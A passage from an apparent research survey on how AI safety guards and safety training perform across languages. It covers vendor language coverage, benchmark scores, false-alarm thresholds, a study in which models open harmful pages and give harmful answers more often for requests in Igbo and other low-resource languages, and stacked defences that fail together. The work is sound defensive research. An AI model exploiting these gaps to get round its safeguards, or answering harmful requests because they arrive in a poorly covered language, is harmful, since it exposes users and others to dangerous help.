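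Support also depends on the feature. Amazon's language list is longer, at 100 entries, for "denied topics", subjects that an operator describes and wants to block. The 16 additional entries include isiZulu, isiXhosa, Hausa, Igbo, Amharic, Scottish Gaelic and romanised Hindi. An operator could therefore block a chosen topic in isiZulu with official support, but the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks do not officially cover the language. AWS warns that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Of the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues used against GPT-4, isiZulu and Scottish Gaelic are only on the denied-topics list, and Hmong and Guarani are on neither list.

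Google tests Model Armor in nine languages and warns that results in others may vary, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. The operator also has to switch on multi-language detection, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Until Google Cloud changed the rule in February 2026, Model Armor skipped any prompt whose detected language differed from the one the operator had stated. Language identification is unreliable for short and mixed-language text, so this rule could have let such prompts through unchecked. In March 2026, Google Cloud announced improvements to the translation of non-English requests, which suggests that Model Armor translates at least some prompts before it classifies them.

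### Outside tests of commercial services

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guards, including five commercial services, on RabakBench, a dataset from Singapore. The dataset contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, a local creole based on English, and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some of the Singlish texts came from web forums, and a language model wrote others to fool five existing guards. Those five included guards from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the test is harder for these three services.

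The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for a selection of the guards.

| Guard | Chinese | Average of the four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.2 | 51.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.1 | 51.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 73.6 | 66.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 86.6 | 81.7 |
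| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| A program that flags every text | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The last row reflects the dataset, in which 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. No guard's average reaches the score of a program that flags everything, so the F1 scores are poor evidence that even the best guards would be usable. They are more informative about guards that miss harm. Bedrock scored 66.5 in Singlish but only 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil, so it caught almost no unsafe texts in either language. This pattern fits Bedrock's Classic tier, which covers only English, French and Spanish, so it is weak evidence about the newer Standard tier. WildGuard, an open guard trained on English, fell from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil.

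A check does not necessarily fail in languages missing from its vendor's list. Model Armor averaged 70.1 across Malay, Tamil and Singlish, which Google does not name among its tested languages. That was slightly above its score in Chinese, which is on Google's list. Llama Guard 3 scored about the same in Malay as in Chinese, though neither is on Meta's list.

Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, compared five classifiers on four datasets that together cover 18 languages. The classifiers were OpenAI's moderation service, a small version of Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian. All five caught many more harmful prompts in some languages than in others. The Granite models did best, while OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma did poorly, partly because they cover fewer kinds of harm.

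Even the smaller Granite model missed requests in other languages that it caught in English. It labelled a question about causing a train crash harmful in English but safe in Bengali, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. Several of the published examples were also missed in Korean, which has plenty of text online. Vajjala ran compressed versions of every model except OpenAI's on a laptop, so the originals may do somewhat better.

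### Tests in African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested 15 models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba and isiZulu. They started with questions designed to provoke bad answers, which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google-led project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for an assistant to follow in the country the question came from. Two other language models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either follows the rules or breaks one. Google Translate produced the African-language versions.

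The guards had to decide whether the assistant had broken a rule. The test therefore measures checks on answers and is only indirect evidence about checks on prompts. It covers misinformation, stereotypes, hate speech, public interest and expert advice, so a guard could do well on it and still miss a request for help with a weapon.

| Model | English conversation and rules | African-language conversation, English rules | African-language conversation and rules |
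|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard, 8 billion | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, 671 billion | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

These are F1 scores. If half of the conversations break a rule, as the design suggests, a program that flagged every conversation would score 66.7. PolyGuard scores lower than that even in English, because it judges by its own fixed categories of harm rather than the rules in the test, so its stable scores don't show that it works well in African languages. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard from OpenAI, apply whatever rules the operator supplies. Their English scores show that they can do the task, so their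 lower scores in African languages are more meaningful than PolyGuard's stable ones.

Larger models did not always score higher. When everything was translated, the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 26 points below the 20-billion-parameter version, although their English scores were close. DeepSeek 3.1, a general-purpose model not trained specifically as a safety guard, had the highest score.

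The average error rate with everything translated was 24% in Swahili, 32% in isiZulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Guessing on a balanced test would give 50%. The researchers kept a conversation only if it and its rules both scored above 70% for translation quality. This left only 74 test conversations in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja, so the figures for those two languages are imprecise. Average scores for the translated rules ranged from 95% in Ewe to 43% in Igbo, and Tumbuka did so badly that the researchers dropped it. Error rates on ordinary text could be higher, because the test excluded conversations that translated poorly.

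### Rules in the user's language

An operator who serves isiZulu speakers can give a guard its rules in English or in isiZulu. In the African results, most of the stronger models did better with English rules. The difference was clearest for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which lost almost 30 points when Abdullahi and colleagues translated the rules as well. DynaGuard, another guard that accepts custom rules, gained eight points from the same change, so operators would have to test their own guard.

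Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* isolates the effect of the rules' language on guards' scores. The test used 30 questions, in English and Farsi, that might come up in asylum cases, such as whether a refugee has to unlock a phone for the Croatian authorities. Three chat models answered each question. Three guards then scored each answer twice, once against English rules and once against the same rules in Farsi, so any difference between the two scores is an error.

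Glider, a guard that scores answers from 0 to 4, changed its score by at least two points for 36–53% of the answers, depending on the chat model. A guard based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano changed its yes-or-no verdict for 10–21%. FlowJudge, which scores from 1 to 5, changed its score by two points or more for at most 3.3% of the answers, but this is weak evidence of reliability because it gave nearly everything a high score. It rated the Farsi answers of one chat model more than a point higher than a Farsi-speaking researcher did.

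Some of these changes may be random, because GPT-5-nano can give different verdicts on the same answer and rules. Scoring each answer twice against the English rules would show how often that happens. The guards also invented details, more often when the rules or answers were in Farsi. Glider, for instance, criticised an answer for misrepresenting people the answer did not mention. Like UbuntuGuard, the test concerns answers. Farsi also has too much text online to count as low-resource under the Common Crawl cutoffs.

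*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on prompts in 13 "language settings", including two for French. Lemofouet and colleagues describe what appears to be an earlier version, ML-Bench, with 14 languages. GPT-5 extracted the rules from 17 local laws, draft laws and official guidelines in their original languages. Language models then wrote prompts directly in each language, without translation. Each basic prompt that breaks a rule has a near-identical partner that does not. A harder set hides the violation in professional or bureaucratic wording, and its permitted prompts mention harmful subjects for a safe purpose.

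| Guard | Basic: violations caught | Basic: permitted prompts flagged | Harder: violations caught | Harder: permitted prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
| BabelGuard, 7 billion | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

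OpenAI's service raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. Many of the rules concern duties in developing and deploying AI, which a filter for violence or hate does not cover. On the MultiJail requests, the service had an F1 of 0.66, which corresponds to catching about half of them.

The comparison also favours the last two guards, because both received the relevant rule with each prompt and the researchers trained BabelGuard on data from the same source as the test. Language models supplied the labels, and human annotators agreed with them 81.6% of the time. The test shows that a guard with general categories of harm can miss most violations of local rules, even in languages with plenty of text. It includes no low-resource languages, since all the languages it covers are well above the 0.1% cutoff.

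### What translated and native test sets can show

A translated test set contains the same requests in every language, so if a guard catches a request in English and misses it in Swahili, the language or the translation must be responsible. But it includes only harms that the English writers thought of, in wording that a translator chose. Prompts written by native speakers can include local slang, politics and customs, but they differ in subject and difficulty between languages, which makes scores hard to compare.

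In Vajjala's results, the Granite models did best on the only dataset without translated prompts. This may be because native prompts are easier to catch, or because that dataset covers different harms. Annotation also affects scores. In a set of hate-speech competitions, the best system did better in Bodo, a language of north-east India with very little text, than in English (F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). The organisers attribute this partly to the Bodo data's more consistent labels and easier examples.

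*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 test sets, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Only eight of the 37 contain only native-written data, and most of the others combine native, translated and machine-written text. Seven of the 27 safety sets focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability sets. Researchers have therefore found ways to collect native data in these languages but have seldom used those methods to test safety. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing.

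Cost is one reason. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, required work from more than 20 institutions, and another project paid professional translators up to $54 an hour. Native data can also be unbalanced. AraSafe, an Arabic dataset, has prompts from eight countries, but about two-thirds of its contributors came from Egypt.

Many sets also leave out local kinds of harm. IndoSafety, the Indonesian set on which Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier, has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions of the state philosophy, Pancasila. Llama Guard's categories include none of these. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or in Javanese. Yet 18 of the 27 safety sets use only the standard written form of a language. Two of the three that treat mixed language or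 dialect as a central part of the test come from Singapore.

Datasets can also lack examples of a well-known harm in a particular language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili, although Swahili has considerably more resources than Hausa. A guard would therefore have to be tested on translated prompts for these harms in both languages.

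Like Zhang and colleagues, Vajjala found harmless questions among MultiJail's supposedly harmful prompts, such as "Who are the people getting married?" A guard that lets this question through is marked wrong.

### False alarms by language

Like most of CREST's test sets, MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts, so it cannot reveal false alarms. The same is true of two of the other three datasets in Vajjala's comparison. Of the 27 safety sets in Mustafa and Wu's review, only five systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless text, and three of those cover more than one language.

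The next table shows which results the main tests in this section provide.

| Test | Harmless material | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and colleagues | 23% of texts | F1 for each language |
| Vajjala | one dataset of four | charts of accuracy on harmless prompts in ten languages |
| Abdullahi and colleagues | conversations that obey the rules | F1 for all African languages together, total error rates for some |
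| Zhao and colleagues | permitted prompts | false-positive rates for all languages together |

These main results do not include a numerical false-positive rate for any single low-resource language. Vajjala's charts come closest, showing that both Granite models flagged too many harmless prompts in general and that the gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was much wider in Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

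The African results allow an estimate for CultureGuard. If a test is half harmful, and a guard has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

If the test had roughly equal numbers of acceptable and violating conversations, CultureGuard wrongly flagged more than half of the acceptable ones in African languages, compared with at most 31% in English. Its English F1 of 86.8 requires a recall of at least 77%, even with no false flags. Abdullahi and colleagues report that it missed violations more often in English than in the African languages, so its recall in the African languages must also have been at least 77%. With recall that high, F1 could fall to 67.0 only if CultureGuard wrongly flagged at least 52% of acceptable conversations.

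Most of the other figures for single languages are also high. HaloGuard's larger model, for example, flags more than half of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. Perplexity filters do even worse. They flag text that a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that attacks look unusual. Mustafa and Wu report that in tests by CSRT's developers, these filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. A model trained on little Bengali predicts even ordinary Bengali poorly, so the filter flags harmless queries too.

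False alarms can also come from local expressions. Singlish speakers may say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) when they are just frustrated. Human annotators understood this, but most of the guards that Chua and colleagues tested treated the phrase as a serious sign of self-harm.

### One threshold for every language

Chua and colleagues flagged text in any language if a guard scored it above 0.5, because most practitioners would start with that threshold. A single threshold works only if scores mean the same thing in every language. Alanova and colleagues' detector needed a lower threshold in Arabic than in English to produce the same false-positive rate, and other guards could need a higher one.

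An invented example shows the effect of both shifts. A guard gives each prompt a score, and the scores of harmless and harmful prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator chooses a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless English prompts, and uses it for every language.

| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
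|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| A | 1.5 | 5.5 | 20% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| B | −1.5 | 2.5 | under 0.01% | 57% | 0.998 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

The guard gives all prompts somewhat higher danger scores in language A, so it blocks a fifth of the harmless ones. Scores are lower in language B, where it misses 43% of the harmful prompts. The guard separates harmful from harmless prompts equally well in English, A and B, so the operator can fix both problems by raising the threshold to 3.83 in A and lowering it to 0.83 in B. No threshold can fix language C, where harmful and harmless prompts have similar scores. Catching 95% of the harmful prompts there would mean flagging 36% of the harmless ones, so the operator would need a better guard for that language.

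Finding these thresholds takes mostly harmless prompts, which are easier to collect than harmful ones. If a guard flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless prompts in a language, its false-positive rate is very probably below 1% in that language. The operator still needs some harmful prompts to tell language B from language C, because the guard flags few harmless prompts in either. AWS and Microsoft both tell customers to run their own tests in the languages they plan to use.

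Separate thresholds also depend on correct language identification. If the software mistakes language B for language A, the guard applies a threshold of 3.83 instead of 0.83 and would catch only 9% of the harmful prompts mislabelled this way. For short, romanised or mixed-language prompts, the operator might do better to use one cautious threshold for all languages and reroute flagged prompts instead of refusing them.

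## What a check on the prompt misses, and which other defences cover it

A check that reads one prompt at a time can miss harm that builds up over several messages, appears only in the answer, or arrives in text the user didn't write. Output checks and multilingual safety training cover some of these gaps. But they mostly depend on the same English-centred data as input checks, so they tend to be weak in the same languages.

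### Harm that is not in the prompt

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) explains why HaloGuard's developers added an output guard to their earlier input guard. A conversation can escalate so slowly that each message looks acceptable on its own. The operator can give the input check the whole conversation, but the conversation soon exceeds the input limit of small guards such as CREST.

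In other cases the prompt is harmless. Someone asks how toxic a pesticide is, and several paragraphs into the answer the model starts explaining how to make it. Even a perfect input check should pass that question, because farmers and students have good reasons to ask it.

Models that search the web or open documents also read text the user didn't write. A retrieved page can contain dangerous information or instructions aimed at the model, and it arrives after the input check has passed the prompt. The page can also be in a different language from the prompt. The operator can run the same check on every page, but long pages can cause more false alarms.

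### Tool use in seven languages

When a model with a web tool receives a harmful request, it decides whether to open a page and how to answer after reading it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured these decisions separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that directly helps with it. They wrote the requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and kept the pages in English.

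The share of requests that end in a harmful answer obtained through the tool is

harmful share = share of pages opened × share of the resulting answers that are harmful

For English requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 21.3% of the pages and gave harmful answers in 44.4% of those cases, so 9.5% of requests succeeded. For Igbo requests, it opened 77.4% of the pages and gave harmful answers in 79.9% of those cases, so 62% succeeded.

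The table shows averages by type of model. The "low" columns cover Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Pages opened, English | Pages opened, Chinese and Hindi | Pages opened, low | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Chinese and Hindi | Harmful answers, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two larger open models | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
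| Four commercial models | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

Across all ten models, the share of pages opened rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. The four commercial models opened about 95% of pages for harmless summary requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests the share rose from 39.1% to 73.3%, so the increase was not simply due to a general tendency to use the tool more. These models also used the tool more often in languages other than English when the request included no address and they had to choose a page themselves.

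The small open models gave fewer harmful answers in the low-resource languages, but mostly because they did not understand the requests. When asked to summarise the harmful goal of a request in English, they succeeded for 99% of English requests and for 10% to 48% of requests in the four low-resource languages.

In further tests, translating the page but keeping the request in English had no consistent effect on harm. Telling the commercial models to answer in the page's language raised their share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% on requests where the model had opened the page under both instructions. The rise was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi, and the 1.4-point rise for Igbo and Swahili could be chance.

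Nawal and colleagues used machine-translated requests that no native speakers had checked. Translation errors probably don't explain the main result, because the share of pages opened was still 23 points higher in Igbo than in English when they kept only the translations that automated judges rated faithful. The commercial models they tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) are well behind the current best, so newer ones may behave differently.

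Every request in the main test was openly harmful, so an input check that worked in Igbo could have stopped it before the model opened anything. The study therefore shows what happens when that check fails, but provides little evidence about harmless requests that lead to a page with hidden instructions. Translating the system prompt and the tool description raised the share of pages opened for harmful requests by 6 to 12 percentage points in the commercial models, which gives operators a practical reason to leave their own instructions in English.

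### Checks on the answer

An output check can catch harm from a long conversation or a retrieved page if the harm appears in the answer. It doesn't stop the model from taking a harmful action through a tool.

A model may answer in a different language from the prompt. When Nawal and colleagues sent requests in Igbo and Swahili, the small open models answered in English 71% of the time, and the commercial models 22% of the time. English answers are the easiest to check, so an output check can work well behind a weak model even if the input check doesn't work in the prompt's language. Stronger models usually answer in the user's language, so this advantage mostly disappears. The output check then has to recognise harmful help and technical terms in that language, as *SingGuard* (2026) points out.

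If a service streams the answer, the check has to run as the answer is generated. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability of harm after every token. It stops the answer if one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. With the scores 0.20, 0.75, 0.40, 0.72 and 0.81, it would stop at the fifth token.

An output guard can also learn to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. In HaloGuard 2.0's first training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without reading any further. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. A guard like this is in effect a second input check, and it will miss many of the same prompts as the first.

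The developers added about 106,000 training answers designed around the guard's mistakes. The guard's average F1 on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms. A separate multilingual version scored 83.1 on answers in PolyGuard's 17 languages, but none of those languages is low-resource, and that version was trained on data from the same collection as the test.

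Output checks can differ widely in how well they work in Burmese. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Google Model Armor's F1 for answers was 47.8 in English and 29.2 in Burmese, where its AUC of 0.48 was no better than guessing. The smallest SEA-Guard model, built for Southeast Asia, had F1 scores of 79.6 and 77.0. However, it wrongly flagged 28% of harmless answers in English and 22% in Burmese, compared with 8% and 12% for Model Armor. The target model can also check its own answers, but this worked unevenly when Atil and colleagues tried it in ten languages.

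### MPO: copying the English preference for refusal

Multilingual safety training changes the target model itself, so it can still work when both checks fail. Only those who can retrain the model can use it, which excludes most customers of commercial services.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe answer s to an unsafe answer u for the same prompt x. They call it the reward gap:

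RG = (1/|s|) × log P(s | x) − (1/|u|) × log P(u | x)

Here |s| and |u| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually much shorter than harmful answers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means that in English, a typical token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as one in the unsafe answer, while in Swahili the two were almost equally probable. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

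MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each target language close to the English one:

loss = (β × RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

RG_English comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is set to 1 or 1.5. With β = 1, raising the Swahili gap from 0.05 to 1.2 cuts the first term from 2.34 to 0.14. The second term penalises changes to how the model handles English by comparing its current activations for an English prompt, h, with its activations before training, h₀.

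The training data consisted of 100 English examples and their Google translations into six languages. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Model | Bengali, before | Bengali, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 12.4% | 37.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.3% | 16.5% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% | 53.7% | 98.1% | 92.4% |

These rates count irrelevant answers as successful attacks. Qwen2.5 often gives unrelated answers in Swahili, so its 92.4% partly measures poor Swahili.

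Llama lost little of its ordinary ability. Its average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.4 to 44.7 in the six other languages, with a larger drop in Swahili (40.6 to 38.7). Its maths score in Chinese, Bengali and Swahili rose from 40.1 to 44.7. Pushing harder for safety by replacing the English gap with a fixed target of 2.0 reduced average attack success to 2.1%, compared with 6.0% for MPO, but lowered the model's conversation score from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 10.

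MPO did less well in an independent test. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MPO to train models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. In Llama 3 8B, attack success fell from 69.5% to 14.9% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 22.2% in Javanese, even though neither was a training language. But it rose from 14.0% to 22.2% in Bengali. In Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 94.9% to 72.4% in Swahili and rose slightly in Javanese.

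Qin and colleagues' method uses two copies of the same model. One receives the harmful request in both English and the target language, and reasons in English before answering in the target language. The other receives only the target-language version and is trained to match the first copy's word choices. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the attack success rate to 4.1% in Swahili and 5.1% in Javanese, with no loss of general knowledge. In Qwen3, one version of the method still had a failure rate of 63.8% in Swahili, but only 6.7% of the answers were unsafe, and the rest of the failures were unusable answers.

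Another recent method trains the parts of the model that handle safety in several languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that it cut attack success on MultiJail from 49.5% to 10.8% and from 37.8% to 5.7%. The starting rates match those for Llama 3.1 in Bengali and Swahili in the MPO study, so the method seems to do somewhat better than MPO in those languages.

### English as Defense Proxy: English requests, local refusals

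Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, first tested whether the language of the prompt or of the answer has more effect on how often a model gives harmful answers. When both were in a low-resource language, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests. The rate was 13.0% with an English prompt and a low-resource answer, but only 2.9% with a low-resource prompt and an English answer. The model was therefore much worse at refusing in these languages than at recognising harm in them, which agrees with what Aziz and colleagues found in the activations of similar models.

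Their method, E-Proxy, trains the model on harmful requests in English, each with an instruction to answer in another language and a fixed refusal in that language. Pairing fifty requests with ten languages gives 500 examples. The researchers then tested the model with prompts written in those languages.

| Llama 3 8B | Attack success, low-resource | General knowledge, English | General knowledge, other languages |
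|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.1% | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Trained on translated requests and refusals | 2.0% | 56.0 | 25.2 |
| Trained with E-Proxy | 0.1% | 61.0 | 44.2 |

The 0.1% is about one successful request out of 945. An older DeepSeek model improved nearly as much, from 29.7% to under 1%, and its general knowledge score outside English fell by one point. Training on translated requests also made Llama much safer, but nearly halved its knowledge score outside English, apparently because it learned to refuse almost anything.

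The knowledge scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they would show if a model refused everything, but not if it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Such refusals are a likely side effect of the training, since all 500 examples are refusals. The wording of the refusals also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which training open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

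The low-resource results for MPO, E-Proxy and self-distillation cover only Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so they are weak evidence about languages such as isiZulu. The percentages are also hard to compare between studies. Untrained Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 25% in these three languages in the E-Proxy study and 41% in the test by Qin and colleagues. Both studies used the same requests, but Qin and colleagues counted unusable answers as failures.

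### When the defences fail together

Suppose an input check misses 40% of harmful prompts, the target model answers all of those, and an output check misses 30% of harmful answers. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(input check misses) × P(output check misses, given that the input check missed)

If an input check misses 40% of harmful prompts, an output check misses 30%, and their errors are independent, 12% get through both (0.4 × 0.3). Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, 400 pass the input check and 120 get a harmful answer. But if the output check fails only on prompts that the input check also missed, all 300 of its failures are among those 400. It then misses 75% of the prompts that reach it, and 30% of all the harmful prompts get through.

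Real systems probably fall between these extremes. In the next example, half of the prompts are in a language that both checks handle well, and half are in a language that both handle badly. Within each language, the two checks' errors are independent.

| | Well-covered language | Poorly covered language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Output check misses | 5% | 55% | 30% |
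| Both miss | 0.5% | 38.5% | 19.5% |

If the defences are weak in the same language, that alone raises the overall attack success rate from 12% to 19.5%. An attacker who uses only that language succeeds 38.5% of the time. This is above the 30% maximum because that figure assumes attacks are split evenly between the two languages.

A second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 5% of harmless exchanges, the two together stop 5% when they make exactly the same errors and almost 10% when their errors are independent.

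There is some evidence that input and output checks fail in the same languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 guard models in English and several Southeast Asian languages, scoring them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On general harms, the average score was 5.7 points lower outside English for both prompts and answers. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores in every part of the test. The averages don't show whether the two kinds of check missed the same exchanges within a language.

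Input checks, output checks and safety training can miss the same harms, probably because they all rely mostly on English examples and their translations. If the English data lack a local kind of harm, or the translator always gets a certain word wrong, all the defences can have the same gap. HaloGuard's input and output guards also use the same list of 46 policies, which makes their decisions easier to compare, but both may overlook a harm that isn't on the list. With MPO, a model that copies its own English preferences can also copy its mistakes in English.

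Training a guard in the languages it must cover can improve checks on both prompts and answers. The guard that Bramhecha and colleagues trained in 11 languages had an average F1 of 88.5 for answers, almost the same as for prompts. Both checks could still fail on the same conversations, however. To reduce this overlap, an operator could build them differently, for example by translating prompts into English but classifying answers without translation, using a guard trained on local data.

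The operator can measure how often both checks miss the same harmful exchanges by running them on one shared set in each language, including exchanges that the input check would normally stop. If the share that both miss is well above the product of their separate miss rates, the second check adds less protection in that language than would be expected from its own miss rate.
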